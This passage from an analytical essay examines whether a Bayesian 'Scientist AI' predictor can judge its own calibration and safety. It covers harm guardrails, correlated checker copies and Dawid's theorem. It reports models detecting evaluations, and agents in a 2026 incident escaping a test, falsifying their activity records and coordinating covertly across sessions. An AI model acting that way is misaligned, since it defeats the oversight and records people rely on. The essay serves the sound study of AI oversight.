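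The alternative is to let Q estimate its own error, as in the interval built from questions about thresholds, but the mistake that distorts an answer can also distort the estimate of its error. In the earlier example, the Explainer never proposed the genetic trait, so Q answered 3% when the ideal posterior was 11%. When the regulator asks whether P_n is below 4%, the Explainer may leave out the trait again, and Q may answer "95%" with nothing to indicate the error. The regulator can ask how reliable that 95% is, and this question also has a determinate answer, but Q would again supply the estimate. Further questions of this sort will not reveal the trait unless one happens to prompt the Explainer to propose it.

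The 2025 proposal acknowledges this kind of failure. It compares the space of theories to a landscape in which height stands for probability, and training to a blind explorer with only an altimeter. The explorer may find a mountain but misjudge the shape of its summit. Confidence intervals are meant for errors like that, which the proposal says will probably be easier to handle. The explorer may also miss a whole mountain, and only a visit to every point on the map could rule that out. Leaving out the genetic trait is an error of this second kind. As a partial remedy, the proposal suggests giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. This would help with C if a pharmacologist had published on the trait, but not if nobody had thought of it.

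Bengio argues in defence that the errors should at least fall on the safe side. He treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on whether its probability is close to 1, close to 0 or neither. He argues that, with enough data and computation, people can trust a "true" or "false". An "unknown" is less informative, because the network may have inferred the answer without its output reflecting it. He presents this as a partial response to eliciting latent knowledge (the ELK of the talk's title), the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred rather than what a person would say.

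This asymmetry would suit a drug regulator, who would rather require an extra trial because of an unnecessary "unknown" than approve a drug that damages patients' livers because of a false assurance. But it is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and the regulator's network was trained with a finite amount of both. Bengio and colleagues compare the rare queries on which such a network is overconfident to the untested conditions in which new experiments have overturned established theories. A query about a new molecule with an unfamiliar effect on the liver could be one of them.

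### Asking whether releasing the answer would do harm

The second self-assessment takes place before anyone sees the answer. The designers first specify a harmful event, H. For a drug regulator, H might be "within five years, newly approved medicines cause organ failure in more than 1,000 patients". The scaffold then asks Q for the probability of H if the answer goes out and for its probability if no answer does. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, where the log-odds of p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtracts:

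rise = log-odds of Q(H | c, do(release q)) − log-odds of Q(H | c, do(withhold))

Here c is the context, which includes the question's background and can include a record of earlier questions. A negative result counts as zero. If the rise reaches a threshold α, the guardrail withholds the answer.

Suppose Q assigns H a probability of 0.12% if the regulator receives the 3% figure for C, and 0.10% if it receives nothing. The log-odds are about −6.72 and −6.91, so giving the regulator the figure raises them by about 0.18. The regulator therefore gets the figure if α is 0.3 but not if α is 0.1.

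The simpler rule in the 2025 proposal limited the probability of harm itself, so a high background risk could block every answer, including unrelated ones. Comparing the probability of harm if an answer is released with the probability if it is withheld removes the effect of this background risk. It also makes the regulator's question much easier than one about deployment as a whole. The rule changes one answer and leaves the policy for all others unchanged, so most of what Q cannot foresee about its future answers affects both probabilities in the same way.

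Because the rule uses log-odds, it responds to proportional changes in risk. A rise from 0.10% to 0.12% counts the same as a rise from 10% to about 11.8%, although the second adds roughly 90 times as much probability. With a fixed α, the guardrail is therefore strict about rare disasters but permits larger absolute increases when the risk is already considerable. Designers who care about the expected number of victims would have to tighten α as the background risk grows.

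The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is usually true when a stranger asks how to make a toxin, but not when a doctor needs to know within minutes which antidote to give. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs a separate analysis in settings where withholding an answer carries its own risk. An answer's benefits enter the calculation only if they reduce the probability of H.

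The choice of H also matters, because the guardrail ignores any harm that H leaves out. The paper calls this choice important and very difficult, and leaves it to people. It says that a definition of harm that could withstand a capable system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but argues that H need not be perfect here, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

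#### One network as author and judge

The same Q that produced the answer estimates the harm of releasing it, so one mistake can affect both. In the example, suppose the 0.10% comes entirely from other medicines. Suppose also that if C is toxic, releasing the figure adds 1 in 150 to the probability of H, because the regulator may approve C and nobody may notice the damage in time. Q assigns a 3% probability to C being toxic, so its estimate for H rises by 3%/150, or 0.02 percentage points, to 0.12%.

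With the genetic trait that the Explainer missed included, the ideal posterior for toxicity is 11%. Releasing the figure then adds 11%/150, or about 0.07 percentage points, to the probability of H, which becomes 0.17%. The rise in log-odds becomes 0.55. With α at 0.3, a guardrail using the ideal posterior would have withheld the answer that the guardrail using Q releases. The guardrail fails because the answer is wrong, which is when the regulator needs it most. A second copy of the same network would probably make the same mistake.

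A wider margin would help if Q's uncertainty about the harm reflected the danger. The 2025 proposal recommends a stricter threshold when the harm estimate has a wide confidence interval. If the interval for the 0.12% estimate extended to 0.17%, a guardrail that used the upper end would withhold the figure. But if the Explainer also misses the trait when Q computes the interval, the upper end may be only 0.13%, and the guardrail would release the figure.

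There are still good reasons to use a judge as capable as the author. The 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Bengio explained in the interview with 80,000 Hours that a clever system could otherwise search for proposals that a weaker guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions. A separate, simpler network might avoid Q's mistake about C but make many others. The formal design also requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm.

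The authors' main reply is that they set out to prevent errors that line up across many queries so as to bring about H. Their theorem concerns predictors that make such errors, so it doesn't cover an isolated, honest mistake like the missed genetic trait.

Other exclusions affect the regulator directly. The authors do not analyse queries designed to mislead the predictor, such as a manufacturer's question worded to hide a risk. They set aside the possibility that somebody chose the data or the prior to push the posterior in a harmful direction. They also leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information for P_n to recognise the relevant hazards.

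With too little data, the answer can hurt people even when every part of the design works. If the trials of C enrolled only healthy young adults, the ideal posterior may be 3%, and the reported interval of 2% to 4% is then correct. The guardrail finds a rise of 0.18, below its threshold of 0.3, and releases the figure. The regulator approves C for patients of all ages, and the drug destroys the liver of one patient in 200.

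## The view that only outside evidence counts

The regulator in that case asked the predictor sensible questions and got accurate answers, but the drug still harmed patients. The regulator would have learned more from a list of who had enrolled in the trials. People who hold the third view think this is typical. They treat a self-assessment as a reading from an instrument, like the number on a bathroom scale. We check a scale's accuracy by putting known weights on it, because reading the number again wouldn't reveal an error.

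Philosophers have considered treating human judgement in the same way. One approach described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* is to regard ourselves as measuring instruments and match our confidence to our expected reliability. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) explores how hard it is to regard one's own convictions as a third party would, as one thermometer reading among others. The regulator does not face this difficulty because it is a third party.

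### What a reassuring answer is worth

Suppose the regulator is 90% sure, on other grounds, that the predictor is safe. It asks the predictor, which answers "safe". How far this should move the regulator depends on how often safe and unsafe systems give that answer:

odds after = odds before × P("safe" | system is safe) / P("safe" | system is unsafe)

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which safe systems answer "safe" divided by the rate at which unsafe ones do. If the regulator is 90% confident that the system is safe, the odds are 9 to 1. If safe systems answer "safe" 99% of the time and unsafe ones 95% of the time, the ratio is 1.04. Hearing "safe" then raises the odds to about 9.4 to 1 and the regulator's confidence to 90.4%. If unsafe systems answer "safe" only 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.95, the odds rise to about 44.6 to 1, and the confidence rises to 97.8%. The regulator hears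 the same answer in both cases and cannot tell from it how often unsafe systems say "safe".

An unsafe system can answer "safe" 95% of the time without being deceptive. The predictor in the earlier example would give a reassuring answer because it had missed the genetic trait. A system that detected all its own faults would be much easier to make safe.

The answer "unsafe" is more informative. With the first pair of figures, safe systems give this answer 1% of the time and unsafe ones 5%, so the regulator's confidence that the system is safe should fall from 90% to 64%. With the second pair, it should fall to about 10%. The regulator therefore has a reason to ask even a predictor whose answers are a poor guide to its safety, although with the first pair it would get the answer "unsafe" only 1.4% of the time.

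Asking the predictor the same question again adds no evidence, because Bengio and colleagues designed it to return the same result for identical queries. A regulator who mistook ten identical answers for ten separate readings would multiply the odds by 1.04 ten times and wrongly arrive at 93%.

Finding out whether 95% or 20% of unsafe systems would give a reassuring answer requires systems that people already know, from other evidence, to be unsafe. Developers could train 100 networks with deliberate faults, ask each whether it is reliable and safe, and count the reassuring answers. The result would be useful but not decisive, because planted faults may be easier for a network to report than unintended ones. Trusting the predictor's own estimate of the percentage would be bootstrapping, which means using a source's output as evidence that the source is reliable.

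### Evidence the predictor could use about itself

This view still allows asking the predictor about its reliability. If somebody included outside evidence about the predictor in the context of the query, it could weigh that evidence as a statistician would. The regulator then has to decide which evidence to include.

The likelihood ratio implies that evidence is useful only if it could have come out badly. If safe and unsafe systems would have produced the same evidence, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A test that every system passes therefore cannot help distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, however difficult it looks.

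The evidence should also exist before the query. Otherwise the answer could influence the evidence, or a developer could wait for the answer and then pick 20 favourable results out of 100. The formal design already protects against the first problem, since releasing an answer can never change the probabilities of past events, but it doesn't stop a developer from picking favourable results.

Outsiders can check a third-person statement such as "system X rated 1,000 compounds between 2% and 4%, and 30 proved toxic", but they cannot check "I am careful about drugs". The third person also helps with the worry behind self-exclusion, because it gives the predictor fewer clues that the question concerns its own situation.

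Finally, the evidence should not depend on the reasoning it is used to assess. If system X itself decided which of the 1,000 compounds were toxic, a mistake in its theory of the liver would distort both the ratings and the score.

#### Documents about the design and the data

LawZero's papers describe a training process that never rewards an answer for its effects. The papers would read the same whether or not the engineers followed them when training this network, so they are almost no evidence about how it was trained. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, likewise treat a company's claim that its product is safe as evidence only that the company made the claim. The training code and logs are better evidence, because an inspector reading them could find a reward that the papers rule out.

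A description of the training data does well on all the conditions. It can show that every trial of C enrolled healthy young adults, which would count against the 3% figure whatever reasoning produced it. The description should come from the people who collected the records. If a learned model sorted the records into observations and claims, the model's summary of how well it sorted them would not be independent.

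#### Scored forecasts and tests

A record of past forecasts and their outcomes is the closest thing to a test against known answers, but it is awkward to give to the predictor. Outcomes observed after deployment can enter only the data for a later training run, which produces a new network, so the new network is trained on its predecessor's record. A network can receive its own record only in the context of a query. The predictor treats everything in the context as true, so a false record written as fact would mislead it completely. It would be safer to write "the audit office reported that 30 of the 1,000 compounds proved toxic", because the predictor could then allow for the report being wrong.

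Tests can reveal that a system is unsafe, unless the system recognises them. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that current models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Suppose an unsafe system fails 60% of the tests it mistakes for ordinary use and none of those it recognises. If it recognises 90% of them, it passes 94% overall. A safe system might pass 99%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 in favour of safety. If the unsafe system recognised no tests, it would pass 40%, and the ratio would be about 2.5. Even then, ruling out a rare harm would take a great many tests.

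The system must also be unable to write its own test record. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test. As Lu and Bengio recount, some agents had developed ways to make the activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of those examined had tried this on a small scale. Those agents had tools and a goal, which Scientist AI's predictor would lack. But the scaffold around the predictor may have tools, so someone outside the system has to keep the scaffold's record too.

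#### Readings from inside the network

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property, such as uncertainty, in a network's internal activations. It could find things that the predictor's answers leave out. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might hold non-verbal beliefs that never reach the Explainer's statements. But probes can also be wrong, so they need to be checked on networks with known faults.

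A reading taken while the network rates compound C cannot exist before that query, but it can exist before the later query about reliability. That is enough, because the predictor keeps no memory and its second answer cannot alter the reading. The statements that the Explainer proposes along the way, however, are part of the output, so as evidence about the predictor they amount to a longer version of its answer. They may still be good evidence about C if a laboratory can test whether some patients lack an enzyme.

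#### Another model's verdict

Suppose a rival model with an equally good record puts the risk for C at 12%. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Kelly compares such cases to two equally reliable thermometers, mine showing 68 degrees and the other 72. He considers it obvious that I should not favour 68 simply because that thermometer is mine. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) distinguishes treating an adviser as a guru from treating one as a peer. I defer to a guru completely, believing what I expect the guru would believe with my extra evidence, while I give a peer's conclusions the same weight as my own. Whether to treat the rival model as a guru or a peer depends on its record, so its estimate also needs outside checks.

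Agreement between models may be very weak evidence that they are right. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction about language, while most of their Harvard contemporaries rejected it. Kelly concludes that when students believe something because their teacher did, their opinions add no evidence beyond the teacher's. Similarly, two models trained on the same medical papers may agree because they learned from the same source.

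#### The predictor's own current answer

The 3% figure can be evidence about the predictor's reliability in only one way. It places C among the compounds that system X has rated between 2% and 4%, whose outcomes people can look up. The regulator can use the figure this way without assuming that it is right, because all that matters is that X gave that answer. But if the regulator thinks C is probably harmless only because of X's figure, it can't then cite X's answer about C as evidence that X is reliable.

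### Whether the evidence must be independent of the reasoning

Philosophers dispute the condition that rules out this last argument. Christensen calls it Independence in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Applied to disagreement, it means that when I judge how far to trust someone who rejects my belief, I should not rely on the reasoning that led me to that belief. Without such a rule, I could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that I am right, so they must be wrong.

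*On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (Christensen, 2018) extends the rule to every kind of self-doubt. A young doctor who has been awake for 27 hours calculates a drug dose, knowing that fatigue distorts such calculations. Even if the patient's chart in fact supports that dose, it would be irrational for him to dismiss the worry on that basis, because he has only his tired reading of the chart to go on. Christensen thinks the doctor should lose confidence even if he calculated correctly.

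Independence does let the doctor use facts about his reasoning, such as that he did the calculation twice. Christensen's example is a restaurant bill. I work out my share with pencil, paper and calculator, check it repeatedly and get $43, and then my friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. I may suspect my friend is joking, because two people who check so carefully almost never disagree and I know that I am not joking. I could have reasoned this way before I saw the bill, so the reasoning doesn't depend on $43 being correct.

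This suggests a practical test for the regulator. A rule such as "when system X rates a sparsely tested drug at 3%, treat the risk as higher" passes if someone could have written it down before X rated compound C.

Kelly defends a rival position, the total evidence view, on which both the original evidence and people's opinions about it count. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture, consults her colleagues separately, and finds that they all reject the proof. Kelly thinks she should become less confident, even though the proof is sound. But he also thinks that a proof correctly recognised as one is very strong evidence, and that a single colleague's failure to recognise it should count for less than the proof itself. Kelly also objects to letting opinions settle the matter. If the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and two people who have misread it hold 70% and 90%,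 averaging their estimates does not make 80% reasonable. Christensen agrees that 80% would be unreasonable, but replies that Independence describes the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and was never meant to correct every earlier mistake.

In later work Kelly argues that Independence is unnecessary, because once I add an expert's disagreement to my evidence, my total evidence no longer supports my belief and I have no basis for dismissing the expert. Christensen answers with two examples of mathematics tests. In one, I know that C is the correct option for only a fifth of the questions, and I see that option C for this question is 15. Then I read the question, 2.5 × (9 − 3), and become almost certain that C is correct. In the other, I do the same calculation and get 15, then learn that I have taken a drug that makes people get four out of five such calculations wrong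 while feeling clear-headed. My confidence should fall to about 20%.

In both tests my total evidence includes a sum that proves the answer is 15 and a statistic of 20%. The proof outweighs the statistic in the first test but is outweighed by it in the second. Christensen thinks the natural explanation is that I can't rely fully on the proof when I have evidence that my reasoning is impaired, as Independence requires. This seems a strong reply to the claim that "use all your evidence" is enough, since that advice doesn't specify how to combine the two items. But he admits that nobody has a precise formulation of Independence. One obstacle is that the same fact, such as a colleague's opinion, can be evidence both about the drug and about my own reasoning.

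The regulator can act without settling the dispute. Suppose one predictor has read the trial reports on C correctly and another has misread them, and both report that their 3% is reliable because the trials support it. On Kelly's view, the first may deserve more confidence in its figure than the second. But both give the regulator the same report, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1. To find out which predictor it has, the regulator must get outside evidence by having its own toxicologists read the trials. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, gives a related reason to keep the trial reports. He rejects the principle that a judgement screens off the evidence behind it, making that evidence irrelevant once we know the judgement.

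The dispute could matter if the predictor corrected its own figure. Suppose X has a poor record on unfamiliar drugs, but 100,000 patients have taken C without a case of liver failure. Independence lets X count the size of the trial, because that is a fact about its evidence. But if nobody has ever scored X on a drug with so large a trial, we cannot tell from its record alone how much the size should help. Kelly would let the trial's result count directly as evidence. Christensen leaves some room for this, since Independence governs only the assessment of reliability, which is only one of the things that determine the final probability. A regulator who looked only at the record and ignored a trial that large would be making a mistake.

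### Which past cases to compare

A record of past forecasts is useful only if the past cases resemble the present one. Christensen illustrates this with a multiple-choice test that contains decoys, wrong options that look right at first. I reject option C as a decoy, and my friend chooses it. If I have usually been right in that situation, I can keep my answer. Now suppose half the trick questions on the test contain double decoys, correct options that look like decoys, and my friend has been right as often as I have when we have disagreed this way on such tests. My reasoning about the question is the same, but I can no longer dismiss my friend's answer, because my record in cases of this kind is no better than my friend's.

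Suppose system X gave 1,000 compounds a 2% to 4% chance of being toxic, and 30 of them (3%) proved toxic. X looks well calibrated. But 50 of the 1,000 act on the liver through an unfamiliar mechanism, and six of those (12%) proved toxic, compared with 24 of the other 950 (about 2.5%). If C has an unfamiliar mechanism, the regulator should start from an estimate of 12%.

The regulator could narrow the class further, to unfamiliar drugs whose trials enrolled healthy young adults. If there have been only three, and none proved toxic, the comparison is closer, but three cases are almost useless as evidence. Even the figure of 12% is rough, because six cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 24%. No formula determines the right trade-off between close resemblance and a large number of cases. The regulator can at least choose the class before the predictor rates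 C, using features that do not depend on whether the rating is right. Otherwise a manufacturer could search the record for a class in which X has never been wrong.

If a rival model disagrees with X about C, the relevant record is how often X has been right when the two disagreed. Two models might each be right about 95% of drugs but only half the time when they differ. X's 95% accuracy is then no reason to prefer its answer.

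The record is also incomplete, because people learn whether a drug is toxic mostly by giving it to patients, and they rarely do that with drugs that X has rated as dangerous. The regulator will therefore know much more about X's false reassurances than about its false alarms.

### Whether the predictor must know that it is system X

Christensen uses another drug to illustrate a puzzle about evidence stated in the third person. He imagines taking part in a trial of a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing, and then being asked to solve an algebra problem. The statement "DC had a 50% chance of taking an active pill" should make David Christensen doubt his solution, but only if he knows that he is DC. It should make no difference to anyone else working on the same problem.

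So a predictor that reads about system X's errors without knowing that it is X has no reason to change its own estimate for C. It can still answer the question "what share of the unfamiliar drugs that X rated between 2% and 4% are toxic?" Suppose it answers 12%. The regulator knows that the 3% estimate for C came from X, so it can correct that estimate without the predictor having to work out that it is X. The scaffold could make the same correction automatically because it contains the code that calls the network.

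This arrangement fails if the context also contains X's rating of C. Christensen points out that other people's opinions can serve as a check on mine in a way that my own cannot. If I am 92% sure of something and learn that an equally reliable friend is 91% sure, I should become more than 92% sure, because the friend might have caught a mistake of mine and did not. Suppose the context includes the statement "system X, which has an excellent record, rates C at 3%". If the predictor does not identify X as itself, it may treat its own rating as a second opinion and lower its estimate below 3%.

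The regulator can prevent this by telling the predictor that it is X, or by leaving the current rating out of the context. The second is simpler and fits better with the 2025 proposal's advice to avoid mentioning the AI in a query. Leaving the rating out may not work indefinitely, since a capable predictor could recognise its own record from published reports. But the regulator has little need to rely on the predictor here, because anyone can check the 12% with a calculator once the regulator has a table of 50 drugs and their outcomes.

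### A second copy as checker

In the 2025 proposal, a second instance of Scientist AI checks whether an answer is safe to release. The proposal describes this second instance as a way of "adding redundancy when the stakes are high".

How much this helps depends on whether the copies fail on the same answers. Let p be the share of dangerous answers that each copy misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

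P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each copy misses 5% of dangerous answers, or 500 out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, both copies miss the same answer in 0.25% of cases, or 25 times. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 2.6%, or 260. If the errors are identical, both miss the same 500.

Adding more copies may not help much either. Suppose the copies share something that makes them always reach the same verdict on half of all dangerous answers, and they err independently on the other half. This produces the correlation of 0.5. About 2.5% of dangerous answers would then get past all three copies, and almost exactly as many would get past a thousand.

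Copies of one trained network share their weights, data and prior, so their errors are probably highly correlated. If the Explainer draws its intermediate statements at random, two runs may consider different ones, and a second run could catch an error caused by an unlucky draw. It would not correct for a genetic trait that the Explainer never proposes, or for trials that left out older patients. The second instance estimates harm rather than toxicity, which may lower the correlation somewhat, but that estimate still depends on how toxic C is. Researchers have begun to measure such correlations between existing models, and a developer would have to do the same here before claiming any benefit from a second copy.

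The same issue arises in philosophers' debate over Independence. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" can mean one particular episode of reasoning or a type of reasoning that someone could repeat. A second run of the same network is a new episode of the same type. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot draws a conclusion from her dials and maps, then notices that she is flying so high that lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. In Christensen's version of the case, the altitude gives the pilot reason to distrust any calculation she might make from her instruments, including one she has not yet begun. Repeating the calculation herself would help with a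 careless slip, but the altitude would affect the repeat too, so she needs somebody on the ground to do it. A fault in a network's weights likewise affects every run.

In the proposal, another instance of the same "framework" could also mean a network trained separately, perhaps on different data and with a different prior. That would remove some of the shared errors. But Bengio and colleagues state their formal safety guarantee for a single predictor, so it does not cover a second network. Separate sessions also do not guarantee independent behaviour. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI agents were supposed to work independently in separate test sessions, but about 1,200 of them turned a shared software service into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Predictors without goals or memory should have no reason to do this.

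Lu and Bengio place the predictor in a larger system with conventional software controls, independent verifiers and human review. They describe these controls as only "partially independent", which seems realistic, since a human reviewer who reads the predictor's explanation first may adopt its mistake. Adding checkers can also block more harmless answers. If two independent checkers each wrongly withhold 5% of harmless answers, and either can block an answer, together they withhold 9.75%.

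A less accurate checker can catch more of a predictor's errors than a second copy of the predictor would. Suppose the predictor misses 5% of dangerous answers and a toxicologist misses 20%. She works from patients' records and does not see the predictor's reasoning, so her errors may be independent of the predictor's. If they are, both miss 5% × 20%, or 1%, of dangerous answers. With a second copy whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the predictor's, both would miss 2.6%.

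## Whether a Bayesian predictor can doubt its own calibration

A toxicologist can conclude from the predictor's record that its percentages are off. Whether the predictor could conclude this too is partly a mathematical question. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a forecaster who reasons by Bayes' rule and learns how each forecast turned out must be certain from the start that it will be calibrated in the long run. The theorem holds for good and bad forecasters alike, so a regulator can't treat such a predictor's certainty about its own calibration as evidence that it is reliable.

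### What Dawid proved

Each evening, Dawid's forecaster gives a probability that it will rain the next day. The theorem requires the forecaster to be coherent, meaning that all the forecasts come from a single probability distribution, Π, over everything that could be observed. It also requires feedback, so that each forecast takes account of all the weather so far. Π doesn't have to be sensible. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that a forecaster is coherent even if they are sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day.

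A tester then selects days to check. Any rule will do, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days after a dry spell", as long as the choice of a day does not depend on that day's weather. Let r_k be the share of the selected days up to day k on which it rained, and f_k the average forecast for those days. If the selection never runs out of days, then

Π(r_k − f_k → 0) = 1

So the forecaster must be certain that, in the long run, it will rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

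In the proof, each day's error is the outcome, 1 for rain or 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. Under Π, the forecast is the expected outcome given everything known the evening before, so the expected error given that information is zero. A running sum of such errors is a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. Dawid divides the error on the nth selected day by n before adding it to the sum. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the whole sum is at most 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a limit with probability one, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error shrinks to zero.

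A related inequality for martingales applies to finite records. It implies that any coherent forecaster with feedback must give a probability of less than one in 30 million to a gap of 30 percentage points or more between its average forecast and the observed frequency over 100 selected forecasts. The bound is the same for an excellent forecaster and a hopeless one, so the assurance "I will be well calibrated" has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the regulator's odds unchanged.

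### A fair coin and a predictor with two theories

Suppose a predictor allows only two theories about a coin, that heads has a probability of 0.2 or that it has a probability of 0.8, and starts with them equally likely. Each head makes the second theory four times more likely relative to the first, and each tail does the reverse. The odds in favour of 0.8 are therefore

4^(heads − tails)

With one more head than tails, the predictor gives the 0.8 theory a probability of 80% and forecasts heads at 68%. With three more heads than tails, it forecasts heads at 79%.

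The coin is in fact fair. After 10,000 tosses, heads will typically be ahead or behind by about 100, which shifts the odds toward one theory by a factor of 4^100, or about 10^60. The lead also keeps returning to zero and changing sides, so the predictor swings from near-certainty in one wrong theory to near-certainty in the other. Nearly all its forecasts end up close to 20% or 80%. Heads come up half the time after both, so the forecasts are wrong by 30 percentage points, and more tosses don't help.

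At the start, the predictor gave this outcome a probability of zero, since under either of its theories the share of heads cannot settle at one half. Suppose 5,050 of the 10,000 tosses are heads. That exact sequence is about 10^939 times as probable under a fair coin as under the 0.8 theory. But the predictor compares its two theories only with each other, and the tosses overwhelmingly favor the 0.8 theory, so if somebody asks whether its forecasts will be calibrated from now on, it still answers with a probability of one.

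### If nobody reports the outcomes

The theorem depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) reviewed the mathematical results in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* and found that a coherent forecaster who knows all previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, while one without feedback expects this only under a further condition.

If nobody tells the two-theory predictor how the coin has landed, it forecasts 50% for every toss. It is also certain that heads will come up either 20% or 80% of the time, so it is certain that its forecasts are miscalibrated. The coin is fair, so the forecasts are in fact perfectly calibrated, and the predictor is wrong about its own calibration, as it is when it gets feedback.

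Scientist AI would usually be in the second situation, since it receives outcomes only if a user puts them into the context. It could therefore express some doubt about its calibration. Suppose it rates 1,000 drugs at 3% each, and all of them contain the same poorly tested ingredient. It could coherently assign a 50% probability to none being toxic and a 50% probability to 60 being toxic. A regulator would want to know this, because clustered errors are more dangerous than scattered ones. But the expected number of toxic drugs must still be 30, the sum of the 1,000 ratings. The predictor's doubt is also limited to theories it already considers. Without feedback, for example, the coin predictor was uncertain between 20% and 80%, but it ruled out the true value.

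### Whether the certainty is a defect

Dawid was troubled by his own theorem because it conflicted with a principle that appealed to him. The principle was a version of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give probability zero to something that might really happen. Miscalibration often does happen. Dawid wrote that the conflict shook his confidence that the theory of coherence applies everywhere. The only escape he could see was a distribution that would be calibrated whatever sequence of events occurred, and he doubted that one existed.

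*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved him right. For any Π, the chance of rain can be made to depend on the forecast x. If x is at most 50%, the chance is x plus 50 percentage points. If x is higher, the chance is 100% minus x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast. No value of x equals the resulting chance, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value used repeatedly.

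Governments, unlike the weather, can respond to forecasts. The earlier drug rescue example, in which no published figure could come true, works much like Oakes's construction. A forecaster cannot coherently believe that every figure it could announce would change the event's probability to a different one while also announcing its own probability for the event. Scientist AI avoids that contradiction because the released figure is separate from Q's own probability.

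Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, used the problem to argue against Bayesianism as an account of rationality ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). In his main example, an agent sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic. Any finite stretch is compatible with both answers. Belot calls an agent open-minded if some further digits could always push its probability for "periodic" to one half or more, and others could push it below. An adversary can keep such an agent from ever settling on an answer by alternating forever between digits that raise the probability and digits that lower it.

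Every method of guessing, Bayesian or not, has strings that defeat it. Belot objects that a Bayesian must assign probability zero to encountering such a string. He proves that these strings are "typical" for open-minded agents, and that strings on which a forecaster is miscalibrated are typical too. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) develops the second result.

"Typical" is a topological term here and doesn't mean "probable". Roughly, a kind of string is typical if an adversary who takes turns with an opponent in choosing blocks of digits can always force a string of that kind. Strings in which the proportion of heads converges to one half are atypical in this sense, yet a fair coin produces one with probability one. Belot's results therefore don't suggest that a predictor will usually be miscalibrated about drugs, but they do show that its certainty of success doesn't depend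 on how hard the problem is, which makes that certainty useless as evidence.

Elga, in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), argues that Belot's argument fails against Bayesians who drop countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Without that rule, a Bayesian may doubt that the evidence will lead to the truth. Dawid had also assumed the rule, but thought that his general conclusion would hold without it. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, also answer Belot's argument. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) raises the seemingly serious objection that the "modest" probabilities they and Elga propose can be deceptive, meaning that they may converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

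Another reply keeps the usual rules but questions how much infinity matters. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* argues that most of Belot's worries disappear if we think of convergence in terms of a large but finite number of observations. Kadane had made a similar point about Dawid's theorem, saying that it is reasonable to believe one will have learned everything learnable in the infinitely distant future. *Pride and Probability* takes a middle position. It finds that convergence is typical for several natural classes of problem, but not for all problems in sufficiently complex classes.

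These replies may well show that Bayesians are not guilty of irrational pride, but they don't help the regulator much. Over 100 forecasts, the predictor is no longer completely certain of being within 30 points, but it still gives less than one chance in 30 million to being off by more than that. The two-theory coin predictor does the same.

### What a reassuring answer reports

The certainty is justified in one situation. Dawid notes that the forecasts will in fact become calibrated if the forecaster's model includes the true distribution of the data, the prior does not exclude it, and the data can identify it. Bengio and colleagues similarly assume that the system can express at least one correct causal model.

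Suppose the prior gives the correct account of the world a weight w. The prior probability of any event A is then at least w times A's true probability, so

true probability of A ≤ Π(A) / w

If w is one in a million and the predictor gives a badly miscalibrated record a probability of one in a billion, the true probability of that record is at most one in a thousand. The two-theory predictor gave the fair coin a weight of zero, so the formula gives no such bound in that case.

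A positive weight may still be too small to help for a long time. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, an account that takes 1,000 bits to write down might have a weight of 2^−1000. If the error is 30 points, the bound combined with the inequality for finite records then rules out nothing until the record contains about 3,900 forecasts. If the error is three points, it takes about 385,000, which is more than the number of drugs regulators approve.

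So the predictor's answer that it is reliable follows from its assumption that one of its theories is correct. Asking about that assumption directly doesn't help, because the theories' probabilities add up to one, which makes the predictor certain that one of them is true. Estimates of computational error can't expose the problem either, because the coin predictor's arithmetic was perfect.

### A theory for everything else

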